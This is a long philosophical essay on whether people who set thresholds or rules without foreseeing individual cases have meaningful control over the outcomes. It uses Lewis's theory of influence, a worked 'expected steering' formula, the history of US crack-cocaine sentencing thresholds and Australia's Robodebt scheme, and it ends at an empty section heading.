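# Whether setting parameters without foreseeing their effects on individual cases counts as meaningful influence

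## The claim, the objection and the terms needed to judge them

Parameter-setting is the choice of an objective, threshold, weight, rule or framing that an institution or a machine then applies to many cases. A legislature does it when it sets the pension age, and an engineer does it when she decides which answers earn a language model a reward in training. One such choice can settle thousands of outcomes, and the person who makes it seldom knows anything about the people it affects. It is an open question in moral philosophy, law and safety engineering whether that person controls what happens to them or is only one of the causes.

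Suppose a city housing office has 10,000 applications for help, and a formula scores each applicant's risk of eviction from 0 to 100. The office assigns a caseworker to everyone who scores 70 or more, which is 1,000 people. The official in charge then lowers the cutoff to 65, which raises the number to 1,400. She has decided 400 outcomes, because those 400 people would not have had a caseworker under the old cutoff, but she knows none of them. She has also hired no new caseworkers, so each of the office's 50 now has 28 clients instead of 20. She can only guess whether the change will lead to fewer evictions or more.

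The claim is that she has real control. She picked the number on purpose, the office applied it faithfully, and the treatment of 400 people followed from it. No caseworker has nearly as much say over who gets help. On this view, anyone who denies her control because she cannot name the 400 is confusing control over what happens to people with knowing who they are.

The objection is that the official could not anticipate whom her choice would affect, or how. Similarly, someone who throws a switch in a dark building changes what happens on every floor without seeing the effects. The objector grants that the official made a difference but denies that she directed the results.

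Part of this disagreement is about words. A person has *influence* over an outcome if choosing differently would have changed it, whether or not she knew how. She has *control* if she can use that influence to bring outcomes closer to her aims. She has *responsibility* for an outcome if she has to answer for it, so that praise or blame is appropriate. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, trace the word to the Latin *respondeo* and the idea of being answerable.

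Any of these can hold without another. A driver who turns into a side street on a whim, and so delays an ambulance he never saw, has influence over the patient's fate and no control over it, and most people would not blame him. A night guard who drinks himself to sleep cannot steer anything while the warehouse burns, and he still answers for the damage. If a gunman forces a clerk to move the cutoff, the clerk can steer the numbers as well as ever, but the blame falls on the gunman. Porter and colleagues would describe the clerk differently, because they tie responsibility to a kind of control that a person has only when she acts from neither compulsion nor ignorance. The thinner definition keeps excuses out of control, which lets one ask about steering and about blame separately. (Meaningful human control, a standard first proposed for autonomous weapons, joins them again: people must control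 a system well enough to answer for what it does.)

A *case-level effect* is what a chosen parameter does to one person, target or output, such as giving a caseworker to a woman with a score of 67. An *aggregate effect* is what the parameter does to totals, rates or averages over all cases, such as the 400 extra clients or the yearly number of evictions.

### Influence needs no knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis (2000) defined influence precisely in *Causation As Influence*. A cause C influences an effect E if a substantial range of slightly different versions of C, which Lewis calls alterations, would have brought about a range of alterations of E, at least some of them different from one another. Lewis describes this pattern as "dependence of how, when, and whether upon how, when, and whether".

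The cutoff fits this well. An applicant who scores 67 gets a caseworker if the cutoff is 60 or 65 but not if it is 70 or 75, so the official's choice influences *whether* that applicant gets help. An applicant who scores 95 gets a caseworker at every cutoff in that range, but the choice still influences *how* that applicant is helped, because a caseworker with 28 clients has less time for each. The official therefore influenced more people than the 400 she is likely to think of.

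Lewis wanted ranges of alterations because checking only whether the effect would have happened without the cause fails when a backup would have produced the same effect. In his example, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who obey the superior officer. If either man had stayed silent, the soldiers would still have advanced. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" instead, they would have retreated, but changing the sergeant's order would have made almost no difference. Similarly, if a ministry's rule fixes the cutoff at 65 whatever the local official types in, an official who types 65 influences nobody.

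Lewis's definition does not refer to what anybody knew. He discusses a contest in which Black makes a move, Red answers it and wins, and he counts Black's move among the causes of Red's victory even though Black wanted the opposite. He remarks that every historian knows actions often have unintended and unwanted consequences. So if the new cutoff spreads the caseworkers too thin and evictions rise, the official has influenced the number of evictions just as much as if she had reduced it.

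This helps the claim less than it might seem to, because it takes very little to have influence. Lewis admits that even a distant planet makes a minute difference to the path of a thrown rock. He answers that influence comes in degrees, which depend on how many alterations of the cause make a difference and how large the differences are. The official has far more influence than the planet by this measure, but nobody in the dispute denies that she has influence, and having a large degree of it does not by itself make it meaningful.

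The account also has critics, and one of their test cases bears on responsibility. In a story that Lewis takes from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and would seize control of his brain if she saw him about to do otherwise. Jones behaves as she hopes, unprompted, and she does nothing. No change in Jones's initial brain state would have altered the result, so that state does not influence his behaviour directly, yet the story is meant to show that Jones is responsible for the act. Lewis still counts the brain state as a cause because two steps of influence connect it to the behaviour. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, thinks a counterexample due to Ned Hall is a stronger objection than one by Jonathan Schaffer, because it contains no such chain. In the housing office, nobody is waiting to force the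 result and the cutoff plainly makes a difference, so this dispute matters little to the official's case. Frankfurt's story does show that a person can be responsible without influencing the final outcome.

### Being able to, and knowing which act would do it

Whether influence amounts to control also depends on the agent's aims and what she knows of the means. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, starts from an example by Peter Morriss, a theorist of social power. A man pulls out his wallet to give alms, and a thief sees it and robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he exercised no power over the thief. Abizadeh then replaces the man with an undercover police officer who wants a known mugger to strike. The gesture and the robbery are the same, but the officer has got the mugger to do what he wanted.

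Morriss also distinguishes ability from epistemic ability. A person's ability is what she could bring about through some act open to her, while her epistemic ability is what she could bring about given what she knows about which act to choose. In an example that Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, borrows from Carlson, Maisy wants to open a safe. She is physically able to dial the combination, 448-961-5237, but does not know it. Schwarz says that she can open the safe "effectively", because she could form an intention to dial that exact number, and this would cause the safe to open. She cannot open it "transparently", because she does not know which intention would work. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, Schwarz argues, we would not blame Maisy for leaving it shut, and it seems wrong to say that she was obliged to open it.

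The objector can say that the official is in Maisy's position. Some cutoff would give the city the fewest evictions, and the official is free to type any number, but she does not know which one it is. That is a fair description, but partial knowledge is more useful to the official than to Maisy. If any ten digits might be the combination, Maisy's guess has one chance in ten billion, and getting nine digits right is no better than getting none right. The official may only need to know whether to raise or lower the cutoff, and a cutoff close to the best one will probably do nearly as much good.

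For that reason, a graded notion of control suits the official better than an all-or-nothing one. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which she can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Two agents may both be able to reach a result while one is more likely to succeed, and the same agent may have a lot of power over one outcome and little over another. Gilabert also lists the unintended effects of power separately from the outcomes an agent can bring about at will. On this account, the official has nearly complete power over how many people the office flags and an unknown amount over evictions.

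Abizadeh goes further. He describes a prime minister who cannot reliably predict any of the consequences of her options, and who acts from habit or out of duty to procedure. He argues that it would be absurd to conclude that her high office gives her no power to bring about anything beyond the act itself. Even if she does not care which results follow, she favours acting as she does and favours her action being effective, and Abizadeh thinks this attitude links the results to her agency closely enough. He says the same of a high-ranking civil servant who cares only about correct procedure and whose decisions change many lives.

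This seems right about power, but it doesn't address control. A prime minister who is indifferent between the outcomes has no aim, so one cannot ask whether she steered well. The housing official does have an aim, which is to reduce evictions. Abizadeh gives the official's critics a good reason not to treat her as a bystander, but doesn't show whether lowering the cutoff helped reduce evictions.

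### Not knowing whom, and not knowing how

The objection conflated two complaints, that the official did not know *whom* her choice would affect and that she did not know *how* it would affect them. One of these weakens the claim that she had meaningful influence much more than the other.

*Ignorance of cases* means knowing how any given case would be treated but not which cases will arise. The official knows exactly what the office will do with anyone who scores 67 next month, but she doesn't know who that will be.

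*Ignorance of the mapping* means not knowing what the system will do with a case, even when the case is fully described. Suppose the office replaces its formula with a model trained on ten years of files, and the official tells the engineers to retrain it with more emphasis on missed rent. She could read an applicant's complete file and still not know whether the retrained model will put that person above the cutoff.

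Porter and colleagues, writing mainly for safety engineers, draw a related distinction between causal and epistemic loss of control over autonomous systems. Causal control is control over which capabilities a system has and what people can use it for. Epistemic control is understanding how the system gets from input to output. In their example of a self-driving car, giving the car the capability to overtake is a matter of causal control, while understanding how it will use that capability is a matter of epistemic control.

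Porter and colleagues think engineers keep much of their causal and epistemic control over an ordinary machine. A regulator can approve the first car of a type and reasonably expect the thousandth to behave the same way. But when a system learns, its "transfer function", the relation between inputs and outputs, is difficult or impossible to write down as an algorithm, which is why engineers have the machine learn it. Two copies of one design may also behave differently once each has learned from its own surroundings. Porter and colleagues think learning weakens causal control, because the machine's capabilities can change, and weakens epistemic control more. They also concede that the line between the "what" and the "how" is hard to draw in engineering generally, and harder with autonomy.

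Their health-care example shows how a parameter could work against its purpose. Designers of a system that gives personal medical advice might cap the amount of exercise it can recommend. The cap rules out some dangerous advice, but it may also rule out advice that would have been safer or more effective for a particular patient, in ways the designers did not or could not foresee. They know precisely how the cap limits the recommendations but much less about how it affects patients.

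The housing official is in the same position even with her simple formula. This complicates the division, because whether she knows the mapping depends on which outcome is meant. She knows perfectly how a score maps to a caseworker, but not how it maps to an eviction, which also depends on overworked caseworkers, landlords and the courts.

Foresight can also be aggregate or case-level. If the official learns from last year's files that roughly 400 applicants in 10,000 score from 65 to 69, she has aggregate foresight without being able to name any of them. Her colleague, who knows that his neighbour scored 67, has case-level foresight about the neighbour but may not know how many applicants score in that range.

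Neither kind of ignorance rules out aggregate foresight. Ignorance of cases hardly affects it, provided that next year's applicants resemble last year's. Ignorance of the mapping is a more serious obstacle, but testing can partly overcome it. The engineers could run the retrained model on last year's 10,000 files and count how many it puts above the cutoff, without understanding any of its scores. So the first half of the objection, that she did not know whom she would affect, is weak against anyone whose aim concerns totals, but it keeps its force where the aim or duty concerns each person. The second half is stronger, though its strength depends on how well she can predict the direction of the aggregate effect.

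Blame depends on what philosophers call the epistemic condition, the requirement that a responsible agent knew, or should have known, what the action might bring about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* separates this condition from control and describes disputes about it, such as whether a person must be aware that her conduct is wrong all things considered, or need only be able to notice what makes it wrong. Porter and colleagues note that ignorance does not always excuse, since a person who takes too little care to find out whether she will do harm can be to blame for negligence. They add that as long as a system's behaviour is understandable in principle, the person whose role is to analyse it has a duty to understand it. An official who never looked at her caseworkers' workload would have a poor excuse, because she would be to blame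 for her ignorance.

### Expected steering

A little arithmetic turns "how well she can predict the direction" into a measure of control. Suppose that a change in a parameter will move an outcome by an amount D, either towards the chooser's aim or away from it. She makes the change because she predicts that it will help, and such predictions of hers are correct with probability p. Then with probability p the outcome moves D towards the aim, and with probability 1 − p it moves D away from it. The expected gain is

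pD − (1 − p)D = (2p − 1)D.

This is *expected steering*. For example, the new cutoff might raise or lower the number of evictions by 30 a year. If p is 0.5, the expected gain is zero. The official has influence without control, because her choice matters a great deal to the city but is no better than a coin toss. If p is 0.7, she can expect 12 fewer evictions a year, which is 40 per cent of what perfect foresight would give her. If p is 1, she gets all 30. She can achieve any of these figures without knowing anything about individual applicants.

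When p is below 0.5, the expected gain is negative. Abizadeh imagines a household god who makes a master treat his slave well whenever he means to treat her badly, and badly whenever he means to treat her well. The master always gets the opposite of what he wants, so his p is 0 and his expected steering is −D. Once he realizes this, he starts to intend the reverse of what he prefers and gets his way every time. Likewise, a chooser who knows he is wrong nine times in ten can reverse his choices and steer as well as one who is right nine times in ten.

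The size of the changes a person can make matters as much as how often she chooses correctly. Somebody who is right 55 per cent of the time about changes worth 100 units has an expected gain of 10. Somebody who is right 95 per cent of the time about changes worth 10 units has an expected gain of 9. By this measure, the poorly informed chooser at the top of a large system has slightly more control than the expert at the bottom. The average doesn't show that she also does 100 units of harm in 45 cases out of 100.

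The formula also assumes that a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, which is often false. If a correct change saves 10 homes and a mistaken one loses 30, a chooser who is right 70 per cent of the time does harm on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2), and she would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to do good on average. The formula leaves out who gains and who loses. Twelve fewer evictions might mean twelve families helped and none hurt, or 112 helped and 100 put out of their homes, and those 100 still have a complaint despite the lower total. Effects outside the aim, such as caseworkers resigning, are left out too, and a chooser with a vicious aim can score as highly as one with a good aim. The value of p has to be based on measuring how often designers' predictions prove right, not on their confidence.

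The formula also treats each change as final, which understates what a chooser can do if she can review the results and reverse the change. Suppose the official has no foresight, a p of 0.5, but can count evictions after a year and restore the old cutoff if the change has made things worse. If the change reduces evictions, the city has 300 fewer over ten years. If it increases them, the city has 30 more in the first year and then returns to its earlier level, so the average of the two outcomes is 135 fewer. She can achieve this only if the count is reliable, she can separate the effect of the cutoff from everything else that happened to rents that year, and she is allowed to restore the old cutoff. Even then, restoring it does not return homes to the families who lost them in the first year.

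## Laws written for unknown cases

In 1986, the United States Congress decided how much cocaine a trafficker had to handle to spend at least five years in prison. This set the minimum punishment for thousands of people Congress knew nothing about, some of whom were small children at the time. Anyone who knew the type of drug and its weight could look up the minimum, so Congress knew almost perfectly how the rule would treat any given case. All it didn't know was which cases would arise. That ought to be less harmful than not knowing how the rule would treat them, but here it did a lot of damage.

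### Thresholds chosen in a hurry

The Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986 created mandatory minimum sentences for drug trafficking, which are terms below which a judge ordinarily cannot go. Congress set much lower thresholds for crack, a rock-like form of cocaine that dealers usually make by processing powder with baking soda, than for the powder itself. In 2010 it raised the crack thresholds in the Fair Sentencing Act. For a first offence, these weights trigger the minimums:

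| | Five-year minimum | Ten-year minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Powder cocaine | 500 g | 5,000 g |
| Crack, 1986 Act | 5 g | 50 g |
| Crack, 2010 Act | 28 g | 280 g |

The ratio of powder to crack was 100 to 1 under the 1986 thresholds and is about 18 to 1 (500 ÷ 28) under the 2010 ones. A first-time trafficker with 10 grams of crack faced at least five years under the old thresholds and faces no minimum under the new ones. The minimum for 60 grams dropped from ten years to five, while the minimum for 300 grams stayed at ten.

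The thresholds also affected people whose drug quantities were far above or below them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent judicial-branch agency that writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges, explained in its 2002 report to Congress that it had built the guidelines around the two statutory weights and extrapolated up and down to cover every other quantity. As a result, guideline sentences for crack were three to more than six times as long as those for the same weight of powder.

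Congress acted quickly after the basketball player Len Bias died in June 1986, two days after the Boston Celtics drafted him. Early reports wrongly blamed crack, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Impact of the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010* (2015). No committee held hearings on the bill that became the Act, and members amended it well over 100 times in under two months. Senator Charles Mathias complained that it was "a moving target". A bill introduced for the Reagan administration had a ratio of 20 to 1, the original House bill had 50 to 1, and Congress enacted 100 to 1. The Commission found no authoritative explanation of the final number.

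The record contains more about whom Congress wanted to punish. Robert Byrd, then the Senate minority leader, wanted sentences of at least ten years for "kingpins" and at least five for middle-level dealers, and he thought the amount of drugs would identify the kingpins. A House subcommittee similarly distinguished "major" traffickers, who ran organisations, from "serious" ones, who managed the retail trade. Congress was therefore using weight as a proxy for rank, and whether that worked depended on how much people of each rank carried and on whom the police caught.

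### Who went to prison

It worked badly. The Commission reported that two-thirds of federal crack offenders in 2000 were street-level dealers. Only about one in five did the kind of work for which Congress had apparently meant the minimum sentences. These included 5.9 per cent who did work such as managing or supervising, for which the five-year minimum was meant, and 15.2 per cent who did work such as importing drugs or leading an organisation, for which the ten-year minimum was meant.

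The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Analysis of United States Sentencing Commission Drug Data*, a chapter of the same report, puts the share of street-level dealers in 1995 at 48.4 per cent, so the targeting had got worse. In 2000, 80.1 per cent of street-level crack dealers and 82.2 per cent of all crack offenders faced a mandatory minimum, so nearly two-thirds of the people facing a minimum for crack must have been street-level dealers. Weight was a poor guide to rank for powder as well. Couriers are near the bottom of the trade but tend to be carrying large loads when police arrest them, and nearly 80 per cent of powder couriers faced a minimum.

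Small dealers also got very different sentences depending on the form of the drug. Traffickers with less than 25 grams of powder got 13.6 months on average, while those with less than 25 grams of crack got 64.8. About 85 per cent of crack offenders were Black.

The thresholds don't explain all of this, because the figures cover only people whom police arrested and federal prosecutors charged. But the subcommittee had hoped the minimums would push the Department of Justice towards the biggest traffickers, and that didn't happen either.

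Unlike the housing official with last year's files, Congress had hardly any past cases to predict totals from. Crack was new, and the Commission's sentencing data did not separate it from powder until 1992. Congress therefore could not foresee the aggregate effects either, though it knew exactly what minimum sentence each weight would bring. Congress seems to blame for some of this ignorance. Representative William Hughes, who chaired the House subcommittee, had said that an earlier bill's thresholds of 20 and 100 grams of crack were the amounts that traffickers of each rank would handle. Congress then cut them to 5 and 50 grams without a hearing on whether the lower weights still matched those ranks.

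On another reading, Congress achieved its aim. Senator Lawton Chiles defended the lower weights by saying that five grams could produce 100 hits of crack, and that anyone who had that much deserved severe punishment for the harm it could do. If that was the aim, the law was meant to imprison street dealers with five grams. The Commission thinks the record is ambiguous between the two aims. Expected steering can't be calculated until somebody specifies which aim counts, and a legislature with hundreds of members may not have a single aim. Chiles's argument is also open to doubt, because the Commission later found that the penalties exaggerated how harmful crack was compared with powder, and that three-quarters of crack offenders had no personal involvement with weapons.

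### Changing the number

In 1995 the U.S. Sentencing Commission voted four to three to make the guideline penalties for crack and powder cocaine equal by weight, but Congress passed a law to block the change. The Commission asked for a lower ratio again in 1997, and in 2002 it proposed thresholds of at least 25 and 250 grams for crack, with longer sentences for people who used weapons or hurt someone. By then it had years of past cases to draw on, and it estimated that the proposal would shorten the average crack sentence from 118 months to 95 and lengthen the average powder sentence from 74 to 83. In *Cocaine and Federal Sentencing Policy* (2007), the Commission again urged Congress to act, and Congress did so in 2010.

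Federal courts sentenced 4,730 crack offenders in 2010 and 2,366 in 2014, according to the Commission's 2015 report. The guideline range for a median case with little or no criminal record fell from 97–121 months in 2010 to 63–78 in 2011. The new thresholds did not cause all of this decline. Numbers had been falling since 2008, around the time the Commission softened its guidelines and the Supreme Court allowed judges to depart from the guidelines' 100-to-1 ratio. *Mandatory Minimum Policy Reform and the Sentencing of Crack Cocaine Defendants* concludes that the 2010 reform did little by itself to speed the fall in crack sentences, though it probably kept the old minimums from impeding it.

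The kinds of people being sentenced changed very little. Street-level dealing was still the most common role, and the share of Black offenders was 78.7 per cent in 2010 and 83.4 per cent in 2014. Congress had moved crack sentences closer to powder sentences, its stated goal in 2010, but it was no closer to reaching the kingpins Byrd had described.

The 18-to-1 ratio appears still to be in force in 2026. Davis Vanguard's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Adopts Amendments to Simplify Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) lists no change to it among that year's amendments, and only Congress can change the statutory minimums. A new threshold also doesn't automatically help people already in prison. Reason's *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has called nonretroactive sentencing reforms "the norm". The 2010 thresholds for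 crack did not reach people already serving sentences until Congress passed the First Step Act of 2018, which let courts apply them.

### What the lawgiver would have said

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10), Aristotle argues that laws are general, but that on some matters no general statement can be right every time. A sensible lawgiver provides for the usual case, knowing that the rule will sometimes go wrong. Aristotle doesn't blame the law or the lawgiver for these errors, which he attributes to the variety of human affairs. When a case arises that the lawgiver didn't expect, Aristotle thinks it is right to correct the law by deciding as the lawgiver would have if he had been present and known the facts. He calls this correction *equity* and compares it to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

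Equity lets a judge apply a lawgiver's aims to cases the lawgiver didn't foresee. Suppose a judge in 1990 was sentencing a defendant who had sold six grams of crack, had no weapon and worked for nobody. If Byrd had been in the courtroom, he might well have said that this was no middle-level dealer and that five years was too long. The judge could not have given a shorter sentence for that reason, because mandatory minimums are meant to prevent such exceptions. In 1994 Congress restored a little flexibility with a "safety valve", which allowed judges to go below the minimum for offenders who had almost no criminal record, had used no violence or weapons, had led nobody and had told the government everything they knew about the offence. But the safety valve is also a general rule, and it excludes some minor offenders, such as a small dealer with two old convictions.

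Aristotle's excuse for lawgivers also covers only part of what went wrong with the cocaine law. He forgives a rule that fits the usual case but fails in unusual ones, because human affairs vary. If Congress aimed to catch managers and kingpins, four-fifths of the offenders were unusual cases. Congress had then misjudged the usual case, and the variety of human affairs doesn't fully explain that mistake.

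The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a further difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a public park. It plainly covers cars and buses, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart says that people who make rules are handicapped by relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim. They can't list every combination of circumstances that the future may bring, and they haven't settled what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee. In the park example, the rule-makers had cars in mind and wanted peace and quiet more than they wanted people to be able to drive there. They never considered whether to give up a little of that quiet for children who enjoy toy cars. Hart calls the resulting uncertainty at the edges of a rule its *open texture*.

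Aristotle thinks the lawgiver would have had an answer to the unforeseen case if asked, but Hart argues that there may be no answer yet. A judge who decides whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a toy car makes the rule's aim more definite than it was, so she has some of the control over that outcome.

The cocaine law had an open texture too, despite its exact weights, because its low thresholds applied to "cocaine base", which Congress did not define. In 1991 a federal appeals court on the west coast read the term as meaning crack. The following year a federal appeals court in New York adopted a wider chemical definition, which can include substances such as coca paste, an intermediate product in making powder. A person with 50 grams of coca paste could therefore face a ten-year minimum or none at all, depending on the court. In 1993 the Commission chose the narrow meaning for its guidelines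 because it believed Congress had been mainly concerned with crack, and Aristotle would have reasoned the same way. In 2011 the Supreme Court, in *DePierre v. United States*, chose the wide meaning for the statute. Congress knew how its thresholds would apply to crack but not to coca paste, so the judges who settled the question can't simply assign the credit or blame to Congress.

Relying on interpretation also has a drawback, because judges may disagree. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, federal courts disagreed about whether and how to consider the 100-to-1 ratio. The Commission argued in 2007 that a single remedy from Congress would be better than varied remedies from the courts, since similar offenders who committed similar crimes should get similar sentences.

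### Hayek's case for not knowing

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought it was good that lawgivers don't know the cases their laws will decide. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argues that people are unfree when they are subject to another person's will, and that obeying a general law doesn't subject them to one. The lawgiver doesn't know the particular cases to which the rule will apply, and the judge has no choice about what follows from the rule and the facts, so nobody has singled out the defendant. This is why, for Hayek, "laws and not men rule". Citizens can plan around such rules much as they plan around laws of nature. Hayek had already argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government that knows precisely how its measures will affect particular people cannot be impartial between them.

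This seems to support the objection, because if no one's will determines what happens to the defendant, Congress doesn't control it either. Hayek himself favored general rules.

I think the argument proves less than that, as Hayek's own condition about judges shows. The less choice the judge has, the more the people who wrote the rule have decided in advance. If a man gets five years for five grams, the judge can truthfully say that she didn't choose five years instead of two. Congress can't say the same, because its members proposed the number, argued over it and eventually changed it. Hayek's argument does establish that Congress had nothing against this man in particular. That makes the law impartial in one respect, but Congress still chose what would happen to anyone in his position. The comparison with laws of nature fails for the same reason, since no legislature can change those laws.

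Legislators control the terms on which everyone acts, but that doesn't settle how far they can steer what people do. Anyone could read the thresholds and respond to them, perhaps by carrying four grams instead of five. Twenty-seven federal judges who had all been chief federal prosecutors in their districts wrote to Congress in 1997 that the heavier crack sentences did not appear to deter more than the lighter powder sentences. If they were right, Congress's full control over the terms gave it little control over the drug trade.

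The merit Hayek saw in lawmakers' ignorance also diminishes over time. In February 1995 the Commission sent Congress a report on cocaine sentencing, and a later history by the Commission lists the heavy impact on minorities among the findings behind the position it had held since that year. When Congress blocked equal penalties that October, it still could not name future defendants, but it had every reason to know that most of them would be Black. Lawmakers who know this much can no longer cite ignorance as proof of impartiality. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to steer by counting results and correcting mistakes, because the counting that improves control also reveals which groups win and lose. Counting is still better, since Congress would not have treated small crack dealers more fairly by refusing to look at the figures.

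### When nobody interprets the rule

Even a mandatory minimum leaves room for human judgement. Courts had to decide what "cocaine base" meant, and prosecutors chose the charges. In 2003 the Department of Justice told prosecutors to bring the most serious charge they could readily prove, while guidance in 2010 gave more weight to their assessment of each case. Without all of these people, the rule would work like the cutoff in the housing office, where a number alone determines the decision.

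The author of such a rule keeps control over its terms, and may even gain some, because no official can ignore or soften them. She also keeps the power to rewrite the rule. What she loses is equity. An automatic gate at Hart's park would admit the toy car or stop it according to whatever definition of "vehicle" its designer had typed in with buses in mind, and nobody might notice that there had been a question to decide. (Some AI developers try to put an interpreter back by training a model on written principles that it can apply to new situations.)

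Whether the loss matters depends on how well the rule fits and how good the interpreters are. Suppose a rule serves its author's aim in 90 cases out of 100. An interpreter who corrects five of the ten bad outcomes and spoils three good ones raises the total to 92. One who corrects five but spoils nine lowers it to 86, and the author would do better with the machine. The crack rule served Byrd's aim in closer to 21 cases out of 100, counting only offenders of the ranks that Congress had described. Judges would have had 79 bad outcomes to correct and only 21 good ones to spoil, so even mediocre judges would probably have brought the results closer to what Byrd said he wanted.

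Interpreters therefore help most when rule-makers understood their cases least. A rule-maker without interpreters has more reason to study the likely cases beforehand and check the results early, because the rule's mistakes will continue until someone changes the rule itself, which took Congress 24 years.

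## Robodebt and responsibility for unforeseen harm

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find and recover social security overpayments. The scheme relied on one assumption about how people earn their wages, and applied it to hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom did not earn their wages that way. No judge or caseworker had to approve a debt before the scheme produced it, so a mistake stood unless the person could disprove it.

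The arithmetic behind the mistakes is easy, but it isn't clear how many of the responsible officials did it. Whether they are to blame depends on how much a person must know to be accountable for the harm her rule does to strangers.

### A year's pay divided by 26

These people's benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, which they reported to the government. The tax office also recorded their wages, but as totals for longer periods. The scheme used *income averaging*, which spread each total evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income for each one. It then compared these figures with what the person had reported.

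Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. She truthfully reports an income of zero while on benefit, so she owes nothing. But the scheme averages her A$26,000 in wages over all 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit. Under an invented means test, the benefit might be A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce each payment by A$450, so the scheme would claim that she owed 13 × A$450, or A$5,850.

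The yearly total in this example is accurate, and averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It fails when earnings vary, as they often do for people who move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

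The government did ask people to explain the discrepancy, but if they didn't send enough information, it decided that they owed the money and could take it from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court pointed out that many recipients were vulnerable and poorly equipped to challenge a debt.

Australia's national government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The debts were unlawful because averaging alone can't establish a debt. The government may have overpaid some of these people, so the totals don't show how often averaging produced a debt where none existed.

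### What officials were told, and what they didn't ask

The proposal came from the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. A departmental minute from June 2014 set out the main features and did not identify legislation as an obstacle, according to the legal magazine LSJ. A second department, Social Services, sought legal advice, and its lawyers replied in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on to Human Services at the time.

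Human Services asked for legal advice three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful, SBS reported. The other department had the answer to that question. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes the concerns of two Human Services staff. Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations in 2014 because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Jason Ryman, a director, shared her reservations but felt time pressure to push the proposal forward.

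After the launch, warnings also came from outside, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in many cases. This was a little like Aristotle's equity, except that the tribunal corrected the result only for people who appealed, and the rule still applied to everyone else. Beach thinks that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, "it certainly became clear by 2017". The government kept the scheme for another two and a half years.

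A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, delivered its report in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Several of its 57 recommendations concerned what officials should find out before they act (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). It recommended that departments document the basis for the assumptions behind measures like this one, consult front-line staff about new programmes, and set up a system for spotting tribunal cases that raise wider legal questions.

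The scheme failed even to save money. In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* values that year's payout at more than A$1.8 billion, which must include cancelled debts as well as refunds, because the government had collected far less than that. In 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest, with legal costs included. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, Beach approved a further settlement in June 2026 of up to A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The two settlements together come to as much as A$660.5 million, on top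 of the debts the government had to give up.

The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate them because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reports. It opened an investigation in April 2025 and heard more than 40 witnesses. The NACC's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (March 2026) announced the outcome, and its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The NACC found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about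 government, in 2017. The NACC didn't refer either of them to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated, but none by the other four. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies the six as five officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the proposal took shape and later became prime minister. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result and said it cleared him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet. A finding that someone was not corrupt does not settle whether he was careless.

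### What a person has to be aware of

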